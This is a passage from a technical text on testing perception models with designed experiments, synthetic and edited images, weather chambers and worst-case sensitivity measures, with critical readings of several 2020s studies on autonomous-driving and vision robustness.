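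In the other half of the design, rain has the opposite sign to the product. The recalls there are 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, and the estimate is 5 − 10 = −5, so rain seems to improve detection by 5 points. Averaging the two halves gives the correct 5, but requires the developer to run all eight combinations.

Aliasing is a form of confounding, but the analyst can list every alias before the first run, whereas no such list exists for recorded drives. Engineers grade designs by their resolution. At resolution III, at least one main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, as in the four runs above. At resolution IV, no main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, two-factor interactions are not aliased with each other either.

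### Are eight runs enough for five factors?

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using fractional factorial designs to find out why a vision model fails. The method, SDRS, generates images according to such a design, measures which factors the model's errors depend on, and then generates training images to correct the weaknesses. Sarkar introduces resolution IV designs and gives an example in which eight runs instead of 32 keep the main effects of five two-level factors unconfounded.

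An eight-run plan for five factors separates the main effects only if the interactions are negligible. With eight runs, one degree of freedom goes to the overall mean, so the analyst can tell apart at most seven effects. The first factor has an interaction with each of the other four, and no two of these interactions can be aliased with each other unless two factors always change together. The five main effects and these four interactions make nine effects, so at least two of the interactions must be aliased with main effects. The plan therefore has resolution III.

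Suppose the developer runs all eight combinations of rain, darkness and occlusion and wants to add fog and glare. Fog can follow the product of all three factors, which aliases it only with their three-way interaction. Glare then has to follow a product of two factors, such as darkness and occlusion, which aliases it with their interaction. With the recalls from the example, glare would seem to lower recall by 10 points even if it had no effect. Eight runs can test four factors at resolution IV. Five factors need sixteen runs for that resolution, and those runs can reach resolution V if the fifth factor follows the product of the other four.

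The error does not affect Sarkar's main results, because the first two experiments used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images rather than eight-run plans. They therefore did not test whether a small fraction would have led to the same diagnosis. With one image per setting, as Sarkar suggests is possible, a single awkward background could be mistaken for the effect of a factor. A developer would do better to render many scenes for each setting.

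### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of results among the factors. The eight recalls in the full factorial have a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.03125. Each effect contributes the square of half its size to the variance, for example 0.15² = 0.0225 for occlusion. Occlusion accounts for 72% of the variance, darkness for 18%, their interaction for 8% and rain for 2%. These shares add up to 100%, with no shared variance left to divide among the factors, because the factors in the design are uncorrelated. In the misleading four-run design, rain's share is 17%.

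Results also vary by chance, so the analyst needs to know whether a factor's share is larger than chance would produce. The usual test statistic is

F = [variation between levels / (L − 1)] / [variation within levels / (n − L)],

where L is the number of levels, n is the number of results, and "variation" means a sum of squared deviations. If the factor has no effect, F is around 1.

A one-way ANOVA tests a single factor and treats all other variation as noise, including the effects of the other factors. In the example, F for rain is only 0.12, although rain lowers performance by exactly 5 points in every comparison, because the noise includes the large differences due to occlusion and darkness. An ANOVA with all three factors and the interaction would remove those differences from the noise, and the effect of rain would be clear. F also rises with the number of images, so a tiny effect can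 produce a high F in a very large test.

### Planted biases and what the audit found

Sarkar ran one-way ANOVAs on the loss, which measures how wrong a model is on each image. The first experiment used dSprites, a set of simple computer-generated shapes. Sarkar trained a model to name the shape and deliberately introduced two biases into its 30,000 training images. Shape was perfectly correlated with horizontal position, and only a few of the 40 orientations occurred. The last column below is calculated from the published F values, the number of levels of each factor and the 5,000 test images.

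| Factor | Levels | F | Share of variance in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8% |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 27% |
| Scale | 6 | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Shape has by far the highest F, but orientation accounts for more than three times as much of the variance. The F formula divides by the number of levels minus one, so F values are a poor way to rank factors when one has 3 levels and another has 40.

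The audit detected both planted biases, but it barely detected the position shortcut. Position's share of 0.6% is what 32 levels would produce by chance. The share is probably this small because the shortcut is an interaction between shape and position. At each position, a model that relied on position alone would recognise the one shape it saw there in training and get the other two wrong, so its accuracy would be one third everywhere. Position would then have no main effect, even though it was the only factor the model used. An ANOVA with shape, position and their interaction would reveal the shortcut. Sarkar mentions that such cases may need a multi-way analysis.

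The classification rule is also not entirely clear-cut. It treats any irrelevant factor with a significant F value as a shortcut, unless the training data has a gap in its coverage of that factor. Scale and vertical position both had significant F values without any planted bias, but the results table doesn't label them as gaps.

Adding images chosen according to the diagnosis raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Adding images sampled at random from the full balanced set raised it more, to 82.4% in one version and 85.1% in another. Sarkar calls these random samples oracle references because they draw on a balanced distribution that a developer may not have. But a developer who controls a generator can usually sample all its factors evenly without an audit. The experiment therefore supports using the audit for diagnosis more strongly than using it to choose training data, and Sarkar also considers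 the diagnosis the main contribution.

The second experiment tested a segmentation model on generated scenes with three objects. The 500 training scenes varied only the objects' material and held five other factors fixed. Before correction, background complexity had the highest F value (89.8), followed by light intensity (10.3), occlusion (5.9) and light direction (5.8). The F values for camera angle (2.2) and material (1.5) were not significant.

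Sarkar then retrained the model with extra scenes and a penalty for reacting to the factors that the audit had flagged as shortcuts. The mean IoU rose from 0.948 to 0.998, and F for the background fell to 9.8, but F rose to 134.5 for camera angle and to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that the model, prevented from using one cue, began to rely on others. That is possible, but once the background no longer adds noise, F for the other factors rises even if their effects stay the same. Camera angle went from about 1% to 40% of the variance, but probably of a much smaller total, because a mean IoU of 0.998 leaves very little error. Comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after retraining would show whether the model became more sensitive to camera angle.

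The third experiment tested what happens when a generator does not vary the factors independently. Sarkar compared a clean generator of coloured shapes with a leaking one, in which the "rough" style made objects 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. With the leak, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, because part of the effect of size was attributed to style, as happens in any confounded dataset.

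Sarkar found the leak by comparing the two generators. A developer normally has only one generator, so an F of 7.1 for style would look like a real sensitivity to style. Checking the images directly is safer, because measuring the objects in each style would have revealed the leak before anyone tested a model.

### Filling the space

Designs with two or three levels per factor can't show what happens between the levels. If fog density is tested at 0%, 33% and 67%, a detector whose performance collapses at 40% would give the same three results as one whose performance collapses at 60%. Space-filling designs spread the runs over the whole range. For a Latin hypercube of 5,000 images, the analyst divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices, uses each slice once, and combines the slices of different factors at random. With nine factors, a grid of only three levels each would need 19,683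 images.

The random combination keeps the factors nearly uncorrelated, as long as there are enough runs. Two factors typically have a chance correlation of about 0.01 with 5,000 runs, but about 0.23 with 20. In a small design, the analyst should calculate the correlations before rendering anything and redraw the runs if any correlation is too large.

In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) apply this method to image classifiers, which name the object in a picture but don't locate it. They collected 2,618 realistic 3D objects from 560 classes and built a renderer with nine controls: the direction, height, distance and roll of the camera, the direction, height and power of the light, and the hue and saturation of the background. They rendered 5,000 images each of objects from 100 classes and tested 20 classifiers on them. Before that, they searched for at least one combination of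 settings in which a classifier recognised each object, so that they would not mistake a broken or ambiguous 3D model for sensitivity to a factor such as lighting. Only five objects failed, mostly long ones such as a bullet train, and a classifier recognised all five once the camera could move closer.

For every image, the researchers calculated the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer. They then fitted a linear regression of this margin on the scene factors. After rescaling all variables to a standard deviation of 1, the coefficients are

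β = R⁻¹r,

where r lists each factor's correlation with the margin and R contains the correlations among the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, R⁻¹ has no effect and β = r. Each coefficient is then simply the factor's correlation with the result. In a Latin hypercube, the irrelevant factor X₂ from the earlier example with Y = X₁ would have a correlation with the result close to zero instead of 0.8. Much of the disagreement between ranking methods therefore disappears when the factors vary independently.

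Camera distance had the largest average coefficient, and a greater distance reduced the margin. Roll, elevation and background saturation also mattered considerably, while lighting mattered less. When the researchers added squares and products of the factors, they found that elevation had a strong curved effect, which a straight line captures poorly. Margins dropped disproportionately when the camera looked from far above or far below. Although the nine factors are not strongly correlated with one another, their squares and products are strongly correlated with other terms in the model. Galella and colleagues therefore add up the absolute coefficients of all the terms that involve a factor. This sum ranks the factors but doesn't give the effect of any one of them.

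Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can depend on different factors. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both score just under 70% on the standard ImageNet test and score similarly on these rendered images, but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power.

As with recorded data, a factor's score depends on the range it covers. The objects in *MAPS* fit into a sphere 1 unit across, and the camera distance runs from 1 to 8 units, so at the largest distance an object fills only a small part of the picture. A developer who wants to rank the factors for an ODD has to take their ranges from that ODD.

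### Screening first, then combinations

When there are dozens of factors, developers often test each one alone and then combine those that look important. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The scores don't measure perception alone, because these models both see and act, but the problem of choosing which factors to combine is the same.

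The researchers organised the disturbances into 11 factors with 33 adjustable attributes and 268 values. They applied each value on its own in 18 scenarios, which made 4,824 disturbed tasks, and tested two models on them. The R-Score measures how much of its undisturbed performance a model keeps, with 100 meaning no loss. Changes in diffuse light did little harm, with average scores between 92 and 103 over the range tested. At worst, shifting the camera image lowered the score to 64, random errors in the arm's movements lowered it to 30, and changing the robot's starting position lowered it to 14.

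They then tried 7 combinations of disturbance categories and 15 combinations of factors. From these they kept three that harmed both models badly but did not reduce both to zero, and ran them on 270 scenarios with all 12 models:

| Categories in the combination | Disturbances | Mean R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 16.5 |
| Control and spatial structure | 4 | 8.5 |
| Control, spatial structure and vision | 8 | 2.9 |

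Xiao and colleagues conclude that losses grow as the selected combinations go from one category of disturbance to three. But the number of disturbances also doubles at each step, and the changed starting position occurs only in the first combination. The table therefore can't show whether adding a third category lowers performance more than adding four disturbances from the same two categories would. Between the first two combinations, X-VLA fell from 52.4 to 3.5, while GR00T1.5 rose from 14.1 to 17.6.

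Screening factors one at a time can also overlook the combinations that matter. In the example with eight recalls, rain and darkness each lower recall by 5 points at the baseline, so a developer who can test only one of them together with occlusion has no reason to prefer darkness. A developer who chooses rain will miss the further 20-point loss in the dark. If there are few enough candidate factors, the developer can avoid this choice by running a resolution V design on all of them.

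To find out whether two disturbances interact, say an enlarged object and errors in the arm's movements, the developer needs four runs: one with neither disturbance, two with one disturbance each, and one with both. Mild disturbances work best. If one disturbance alone lowers the score from 100 to 30 and the other lowers it to 40, their separate losses add up to 130 points, more than the 100 available. The combined loss must then be smaller than the sum, even if each disturbance makes the other's effect worse.

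## Can edited images and staged tests stand in for the road?

In a simulator the developer controls every factor, but the street, the people and the weather are all artificial. Two other methods keep more of the real world. The developer can use software to add fog, rain or darkness to a recorded image, or put a real camera in front of real fog, water or dim light in a test hall or on a closed track. Both methods change a factor on purpose, which removes most of the confounding found in recorded drives, but neither reproduces all the effects of rain, fog or night on a road.

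### Adding weather to a recorded image

Fog is the easiest to add well because its optics are simple. If t is the share of an object's light that gets through the fog to the camera, then

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour.

Visibility V is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through, so the fraction that gets through from an object at distance d is t = 0.05^(d/V). With a visibility of 100 m, a pedestrian 10 m away keeps 74% of her contrast and one 50 m away keeps 22%. Software that adds fog to an image therefore needs the distance of every pixel, for example from a stereo camera. If it adds the same haze to the whole picture, near and far pedestrians fade equally, and the edited images lose the interaction between fog and distance.

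For rain, a simple program draws streaks over the picture and may also blur it. For darkness, it reduces the brightness of every pixel.

Darkening a daylight image leaves the street, the traffic and each pedestrian's position, posture and coat unchanged. It also keeps the annotators' boxes, which is an advantage over night recordings. A pedestrian too dim for any annotator to see still has a box from the daylight image, so the evaluator counts a miss if the system doesn't detect her.

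Drawing rain streaks on a dry-weather image doesn't wet the road, so there are no puddles to reflect headlights. No droplets appear on the lens unless the program adds them. Drivers keep their dry-weather speed, and pedestrians don't open umbrellas. In the causal diagram for rain, the edit keeps one path from rain to detection and cuts the others, so the measured effect is closer to a direct effect than to the total effect.

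A dimmed daytime picture is also a poor copy of a night one. It has no headlights or lit windows, and because the camera took it with daytime settings, it lacks the overexposure and noise that a camera's settings can cause in dim light. Wu and Tsotsos (2017) show both faults in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*. At 50 and 200 lux, their camera's automatic exposure set a long exposure and a high gain (electronic amplification). The picture was bright enough on average, but the area around the object was overexposed, the gain added noise, and a detector failed on it.

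### At what strength does the output first change?

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, use edited images to look for a detector's breaking point. They raise the strength of an effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and compare the detector's output at each step with its output on the unedited image. The first failure coefficient (FFC) of an image x is the lowest strength at which the two differ:

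FFC(x) = min { i : output on x at strength i ≠ output on x }.

The outputs differ if the class changed or the new box no longer overlaps enough with the old one. The AFFC is the average over all images, and a higher value means a more robust detector.

They tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, with seven effects from an image-editing library called Automold. Faster R-CNN had by far the highest overall AFFC, at 71.9%. YOLOv11s reached 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. The results for the two YOLO models show how much the effects differ:

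| Effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightening | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

The effects in this table can't be ranked by danger, because a strength of 50% means something different for each one and none of the scales corresponds to a measured amount of weather. The table therefore doesn't show that snow is the most dangerous condition or that darkness is nearly harmless. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the darkening results that the models can work effectively at night, but the test is too easy because it leaves out the noise and blur of a real night image. An ordinary image has 256 levels of brightness, and even a 90% reduction would leave about 26, which is enough to draw a clear outline.

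The rain results may reflect the editing software more than the detectors. All four detectors' confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% rain strength and again at about 60%, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. The two YOLO models have AFFCs for rain of 39.4% and 40.3%, almost exactly where the first drop occurs. With snow, confidence collapsed between 0 and 2.5% and then recovered as the snow got heavier, so an early first failure doesn't show that a detector also fails in heavier snow.

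Failure is also defined by comparing the detector's output with its own output on the clean image, so a detector that mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian in the clean image must keep making that mistake to count as robust. Pettersen and Zhu compare only the best-recognised object in each image, which will often be a large car nearby. The detector could therefore miss a distant pedestrian in the thinnest fog without affecting the score. But a detector that still finds two cars counts as having failed if it becomes more confident about the second than the first. This may be why brightening has such low AFFCs for the YOLO models, even though average confidence hardly changed over most of the range.

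Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog, the average strength at which it first fails. That limit is too generous, because the detector fails on many images at lower strengths. Detectron2's first failures in fog had a standard deviation of 25.1%. If Faster R-CNN's had a similar spread and followed a normal distribution, it would fail below 45% fog on about one image in six. A safety limit should come from the low end of the distribution and be given in metres of visibility. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that the strengths still need calibrating against real weather.

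They also tested whether training on edited weather images helps, using four versions of an autonomous racing car's cone detector. The first round of extra training raised the overall AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the value for sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. For snow, the original version scored 72.4%, and no retrained version scored above 69.7%. The racing team also added pictures of orange cones in the first round, so the weather images may not account for all of the gains. If the same software produced the training and test images, the detector may also have learned only to ignore drawn raindrops.

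### Generative editing, and a disagreement about faces

A generative model can in principle add effects that simple software leaves out, such as wet asphalt and lit headlights. But it can also shrink, move or remove a pedestrian, which would make the original bounding box wrong. The leaking generator in Sarkar's experiment, for example, changed the size of objects along with their style.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) developed a way to handle such side effects when testing software that classifies faces as male or female. Earlier researchers had tested three commercial systems on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found far more errors for dark-skinned women than for anyone else. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers and saw the same pattern on these portraits.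 But almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so skin tone and hair length vary together.

To separate them, the researchers used StyleGAN2, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 faces, had people rate each one for attributes such as age, skin tone and hair length, and fitted a linear model for each attribute. Each linear model gives the direction in the space of those numbers along which its attribute changes most.

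At first the directions were not clean. Moving along the one for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by removing the part of each direction that points along the others. For two directions of length 1, n₁ for hair and n₂ for gender, the corrected hair direction is

v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂.

If n₁·n₂ is 0.3, a step of length 1 along n₁ changes the gender score by 0.3, while a step along v doesn't change it. The correction works only for attributes that someone has rated and to the extent that the linear models are accurate.

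Balakrishnan and colleagues then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Because they didn't trust the generator to produce the attributes they requested, they had five people rate each attribute of each face and used those ratings in place of the intended values. The raters also judged how fake each face looked. After removing the fake-looking and ambiguous faces, along with children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 of the 8,000 left.

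| | Portraits of parliamentarians | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More errors for women | More errors for women |
| Skin tone | Many more errors for dark-skinned women | No consistent effect at the same gender and hair length |
| Hair length, women | Too few light-skinned women with short hair to tell | More errors with short hair |
| Hair length, men | Too few men with long hair to tell | Hardly any effect |

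The two methods lead to different remedies. An engineer who trusts the portrait results would add dark-skinned women to the training data, while one who trusts the synthetic-face results would add women with short hair.

Hair length is a plausible confounder here, but the synthetic faces don't establish that it is one. StyleGAN2 was trained mostly on pictures of white people, so it may not reproduce all the variation in dark skin that makes real faces difficult to classify. The researchers also mention earrings as a possible influence they did not record. Whatever the cause, the classifiers failed the dark-skinned women in the portraits more often.

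A developer who edits street scenes can use the same safeguards. After each edit, people should check the number, position and apparent size of the pedestrians. A detector is less suitable for this check because any weakness it has in rain would affect the labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided labelling faces with a classifier for the same reason.

### Fog and rain in a test hall

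In a weather chamber, the fog and the camera are real, and the developer decides what stands in front of the camera. Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, used a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, where they could reduce visibility to 20 m. A dummy car moved away from the camera at 20 km/h over 50 m. They recorded five runs in fog and five without, and took 220 frames from each, so both conditions cover nearly the same distances.

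Six of the eight detectors that Rothmeier and Huber tested had an AP of at least 0.98 without fog. In fog, the AP of these six ranged from 0.181 to 0.807, so the clear-weather score was almost useless for predicting the score in fog. The smallest loss of all eight was 0.192, for one version of RetinaNet, and the largest was 0.839, for a version of YOLOv3. A second RetinaNet, trained for three times as long, lost 0.482. Rothmeier and Huber suspect that the longer training made it fit clear images too closely. The test used a single dummy car in a single density of fog, so these figures can't be generalized to other traffic.

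Other researchers used the same hall to vary the intensity of rain and fog. *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, by Fadl, Schön and colleagues, describes recordings of a dummy pedestrian, a car and a ball at ten distances from 5 to 50 m, with five rates of rain, from 20 to 100 mm/h, at each distance. For fog, they filled the hall until visibility was about 8 m and kept recording as it rose to 100 m. The fog drifts, so they recommend averaging over at least 30 seconds before matching images to a visibility.

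They report the confidence of two detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, for the pedestrian:

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | Not found | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | Not found | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Rain began to matter at about 30 m, so rain and distance interact. The last row is surprising because at a distance equal to the visibility, only 5% of the light should get through. Perhaps the fog was thinner between the camera and the dummy than at the instrument, which measures visibility in one place.

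The hall's rain is also far heavier than most rain on the road. Its lowest rate, 20 mm/h, is about six times the highest rate in the nuScenes data that Kuznietsov and colleagues analysed (3.4 mm/h). Neither source covers the rates in between, which include a lot of ordinary heavy rain. Fadl and colleagues also varied the light only in dry conditions, so their recordings can't show how darkness and rain combine.

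### Water on the windshield only

For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a report on driver assistance systems by the American motoring organisation AAA, testers sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windshields of moving cars. They ran the test in daytime on dry asphalt, with the wipers on and no water aimed at the radar. The test therefore isolates one mediator of rain's effect, water on the glass in front of the camera, from rain's other effects.

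The testers drove three models towards a stationary dummy car to see whether automatic emergency braking would prevent a collision. They left out the braking results of a fourth model because it brakes by radar alone. According to AAA, 17% of the runs with spray at 25 mph ended in a collision, and none of the runs without it did. At 35 mph, 33% of the runs with spray and 17% of those without it ended in a collision.

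| Collisions / runs | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, spray | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

The whole increase comes from the Toyota, so the average effect of the spray across the three models doesn't match its effect on any of them. The 17% collision rate at 25 mph is also slightly too low, since it seems to count 12 runs. The testers made only 10, because they stopped the Toyota's trial after two collisions to protect the car, so the rate should be 20%.

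At 35 mph the Toyota gave its warning at 127 feet on average with spray and 129 feet without, and it started to brake at 77 feet in both cases. Measuring only detection distance would have shown almost no effect. Yet one run with spray ended in an impact at 22 mph, perhaps because the camera lost the dummy after braking had begun. Even without spray, the car had stopped less than a foot from the dummy in all four runs, so on a wet road, where braking distances are longer, a perfect camera might not have prevented contact.

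### A grid of light levels and camera settings

Wu and Tsotsos took their dim pictures as part of a full factorial experiment. They photographed five objects, including a bicycle and a chair, at every combination of seven light levels, eight exposure times and eight gain levels, for a total of 2,240 images. The four detectors they tested are long out of date, but the design separates the effect of darkness from the effect of the camera's response to it, which is possible with few road datasets.

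Each detector worked with only some of the camera settings, and those settings varied with the light. Short exposures and low gain worked best in bright scenes, and longer exposures and higher gain in dim ones. The measured effect of darkness therefore depends on how the camera is set. Keeping the camera at its daylight settings exaggerates the harm from darkness, while letting it adjust automatically measures the total effect of darkness with that particular exposure software.

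Better software can remove part of this effect. When Wu and Tsotsos chose the settings from the measured light level instead of using automatic exposure, mAP rose from 0.48 to as much as 0.60 for one detector and from 0.38 to 0.51 for another. A third gained up to 0.06, and the fourth did slightly worse. The score for each combination of light and settings comes from only five photographs, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little. At 800 lux, 13 scattered combinations of settings tied for one detector's top score.

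Ordinary photographs can't replace such a grid. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) sorted COCO images by exposure time and ISO, a camera setting similar to gain. Nearly 90% of the images had short exposures and an ISO of 800 or less. Scores for the remaining settings varied widely, and the researchers could not tell how much of the variation was due to the camera and how much to different objects or small numbers of images.

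### The missing clear night

A staged test can also lack the one combination of factors that matters. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SensorRainFall, a dataset recorded on a Virginia test track where towers produce artificial rain. A car with sensors recorded a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at distances of up to 250 m. The team wrapped the dummy in a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain. They noticed that the poncho made the dummy easier to see, so they sensibly left it on in dry weather too. The dataset therefore doesn't include the dummy in rain without a poncho.

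The results below are for one detector, Grounding DINO, and give its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The detector outputs one box per image, so its AP is close to the percentage of images in which that box is correct.

| Condition | Car: AP | Car: mean distance | Pedestrian: AP | Pedestrian: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 77.7 | 108 m | 21.5 | 108 m |
| Rainy day | 68.4 | 122 m | 24.2 | 153 m |
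| Rainy night | 29.7 | 120 m | 19.0 | 121 m |
| Rainy night, streetlights | 50.5 | 108 m | 7.1 | 109 m |

For the car, rain lowers AP by 9.3 points in daylight, and darkness lowers it by 38.7 points in rain. To find out whether darkness does as much harm in dry weather, we would need the AP on a clear night, N. The loss from darkness in dry weather is 77.7 − N, so the interaction is

38.7 − (77.7 − N) = N − 39.0.

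If N were 39, darkness would cause the same loss in both kinds of weather. If N were 70, darkness would cause a loss of only 7.7 points on a dry night, and most of the loss on a rainy night would come from the combination of rain and darkness. The data fit both cases equally well, and more rainy recordings would not help distinguish them. A developer who wants to allow driving on dry nights therefore can't learn from SensorRainFall how much darkness would reduce performance, although data from one more condition would have been enough.

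Even on a closed track, distance also differs between the conditions. The pedestrian was on average 45 m farther away on the rainy day than on the clear one, yet three of the five detectors, including Grounding DINO, had a higher AP for the pedestrian in the rain. Jiang and colleagues account for distance with a measure they call perception characteristics distance. It is the greatest distance at which detection quality, defined as IoU multiplied by confidence, still meets a threshold with a chosen probability. Averaged over many thresholds, this distance was 22.4 m for Grounding DINO on the clear day and 12.6 m in the rain, so whether rain seems to help or hurt this detector depends on the measure.

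Streetlights raised AP for the car with four of the five detectors but lowered it for the pedestrian dummy with all five, even though the dummy was nearer on average. The lights may have reduced the contrast between the dummy and its background, but this is a guess, because the dataset has only one dummy on one track. The amount of rain is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues give it as 64 mm/h in their main text but as 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement.

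### Checking the results against the road

A developer who wants to rely on edited images should first compare them with real ones. Suppose adding fog to clear images lowers a detector's score by 8 points, while the detector scores 20 points lower on foggy road recordings than on clear ones. The edited fog may be too mild, or the foggy drives may have had more distant traffic. If the developer strengthens the edited fog until the score also drops by 20 points, the edit will include any effect of the traffic difference as well as the fog. The developer instead needs paired images of the same place and objects in clear and foggy weather, with the clear image edited to match the measured visibility of the foggy one. The GPS-matched images in ACDC partly meet this need for buildings and poles, but not for traffic.

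The weakest agreement to hope for between edited and real images is that both rank detectors in the same order. Faster R-CNN held up better than YOLO models in Pettersen and Zhu's edited fog and in Rothmeier and Huber's real fog, though the two studies used different versions of YOLO. That is mildly encouraging for someone choosing between detectors, but it doesn't help someone deciding at what visibility a vehicle must stop, because edited fog could reduce detection performance half as much or twice as much as real fog does and still rank the detectors correctly.

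The size of the loss under real fog and added haze should therefore also match at each distance. If real fog reduces detection by 2 points for near pedestrians and 18 for far ones, and a uniform haze reduces it by 10 for both, the average losses match when there are equal numbers of near and far pedestrians. But the haze overstates the loss for near pedestrians and understates it for far ones.

Another useful check is whether the detector misses the same objects in real and edited fog. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and 20 of the same 100 in edited fog. If the misses were unrelated, about 4 pedestrians would be missed in both by chance. An overlap of 15 would suggest that the edit makes the same pedestrians hard to detect as real fog does, while an overlap of 5 would suggest that the equal totals are a coincidence.

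Unintended changes are easier to find with tests that should leave recall unchanged. The developer can run an image through the editing software at zero strength, or ask a generative model to reproduce a scene unchanged. Any loss of recall then comes from the software. For a weather chamber, the developer can compare a dry run inside with a dry run outdoors, since the chamber's walls, lamps and floor may also affect detection. Another warning sign is a sudden drop in recall at the same strength for several unrelated detectors, as with the drawn rain.

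A developer could use the recordings by Fadl and colleagues to check edited images against staged tests. They contain dry and foggy images of the same objects at the same distances, with measured visibility, and the sensors returned to within about 8 cm of their position from one day to the next. The developer could edit the dry images to simulate a visibility of 30 m and compare the detector's results with those in real fog of that density. If the results agreed, the developer could apply the same edit to street scenes too large to stage in a hall.

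Changes in pedestrians' behaviour have to be observed on the road itself. Counting near and far pedestrians on the intended route on wet days would give the weights for averaging the losses from staged tests. An observer can do this without a detector, and could also record how many pedestrians carry umbrellas, since the dummy in the hall did not have one.

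## How is worst-case sensitivity to a factor found?

Most of the estimates so far are averages over settings. If a delivery vehicle passes distant pedestrians on an unlit road every night, its operator needs to know how much darkness reduces the system's performance there. An average that includes town-centre streets can't show this. When there are thousands of settings, finding the worst one requires a search. When each setting has only a little data, a setting may also score lowest by chance.

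### Four measures of the worst

As before, r(x, z) is the recall in setting z by day (x = 0) or at night (x = 1).

| Measure | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sensitivity | Largest r(0, z) − r(1, z) over the permitted z | 10 points |
| Worst-group performance | Smallest r(x, z) over all permitted x and z | Recall of 0.50 |
| Steepest local slope | Largest size of ∂r/∂x over all permitted x and z | Needs recall at many light levels |
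| Tail average (conditional value at risk) | Mean loss over the worst share s of pedestrians | 7 points for the worst half, with the day mix |

The worst-case sensitivity of 10 points and the lowest recall of 0.50 both occur for far pedestrians at night, but the two can occur in different settings. If darkness cut recall for near pedestrians from 0.95 to 0.80, the worst-case sensitivity would be 15 points, at short range, while the lowest recall would still be 0.50, at long range. In the simulated example with rain, darkness and occlusion, the worst-case sensitivity to rain is only 5 points, although the lowest recall is 0.45.

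*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports both worst-case error and worst degradation for forecasting models that receive faulty sensor data. It scores robustness by the worst degradation, since a model may have a low worst-case error only because its error on clean data is low. Each model has a single clean score, so the fault that degrades it most also produces its highest error. A detector's two worst cases can differ because its daytime recall varies with distance.

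Worst-group performance also depends on how hard the group is. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical models, points out that the best achievable score can differ between groups. A pedestrian eight pixels wide may be difficult for any detector, so more training may not fix low recall for such pedestrians.

The steepest slope can occur where the total loss is small. Suppose recall for near pedestrians drops by 5 points, all between 10 and 5 lux, while recall for far pedestrians drops steadily by 10 points between 110 and 10 lux. The slope is 1 point per lux for near pedestrians and 0.1 for far ones. A developer choosing the light level at which the vehicle must slow down needs to know about the sudden drop for near pedestrians, even though the total loss is twice as large for far ones.

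### Grid, adaptive search and surrogate models

Five factors at ten levels each give 100,000 settings, and the detector has to run on each one by day and at night. A full grid soon requires too many runs, as in the NIST stop-sign experiment, and a coarse grid can miss a narrow range in which the detector fails.

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next test. The developer might start with 100 settings spread over the whole space, pick the ten with the largest losses from darkness, and test small changes to those ten. This needs far fewer runs, but the search can miss the largest loss. If it starts near a 12-point loss for occluded pedestrians in rain, every small change may give a smaller loss, and the search will stop without reaching a 30-point loss for pedestrians against a dark hedge. Restarting from several settings reduces this risk.

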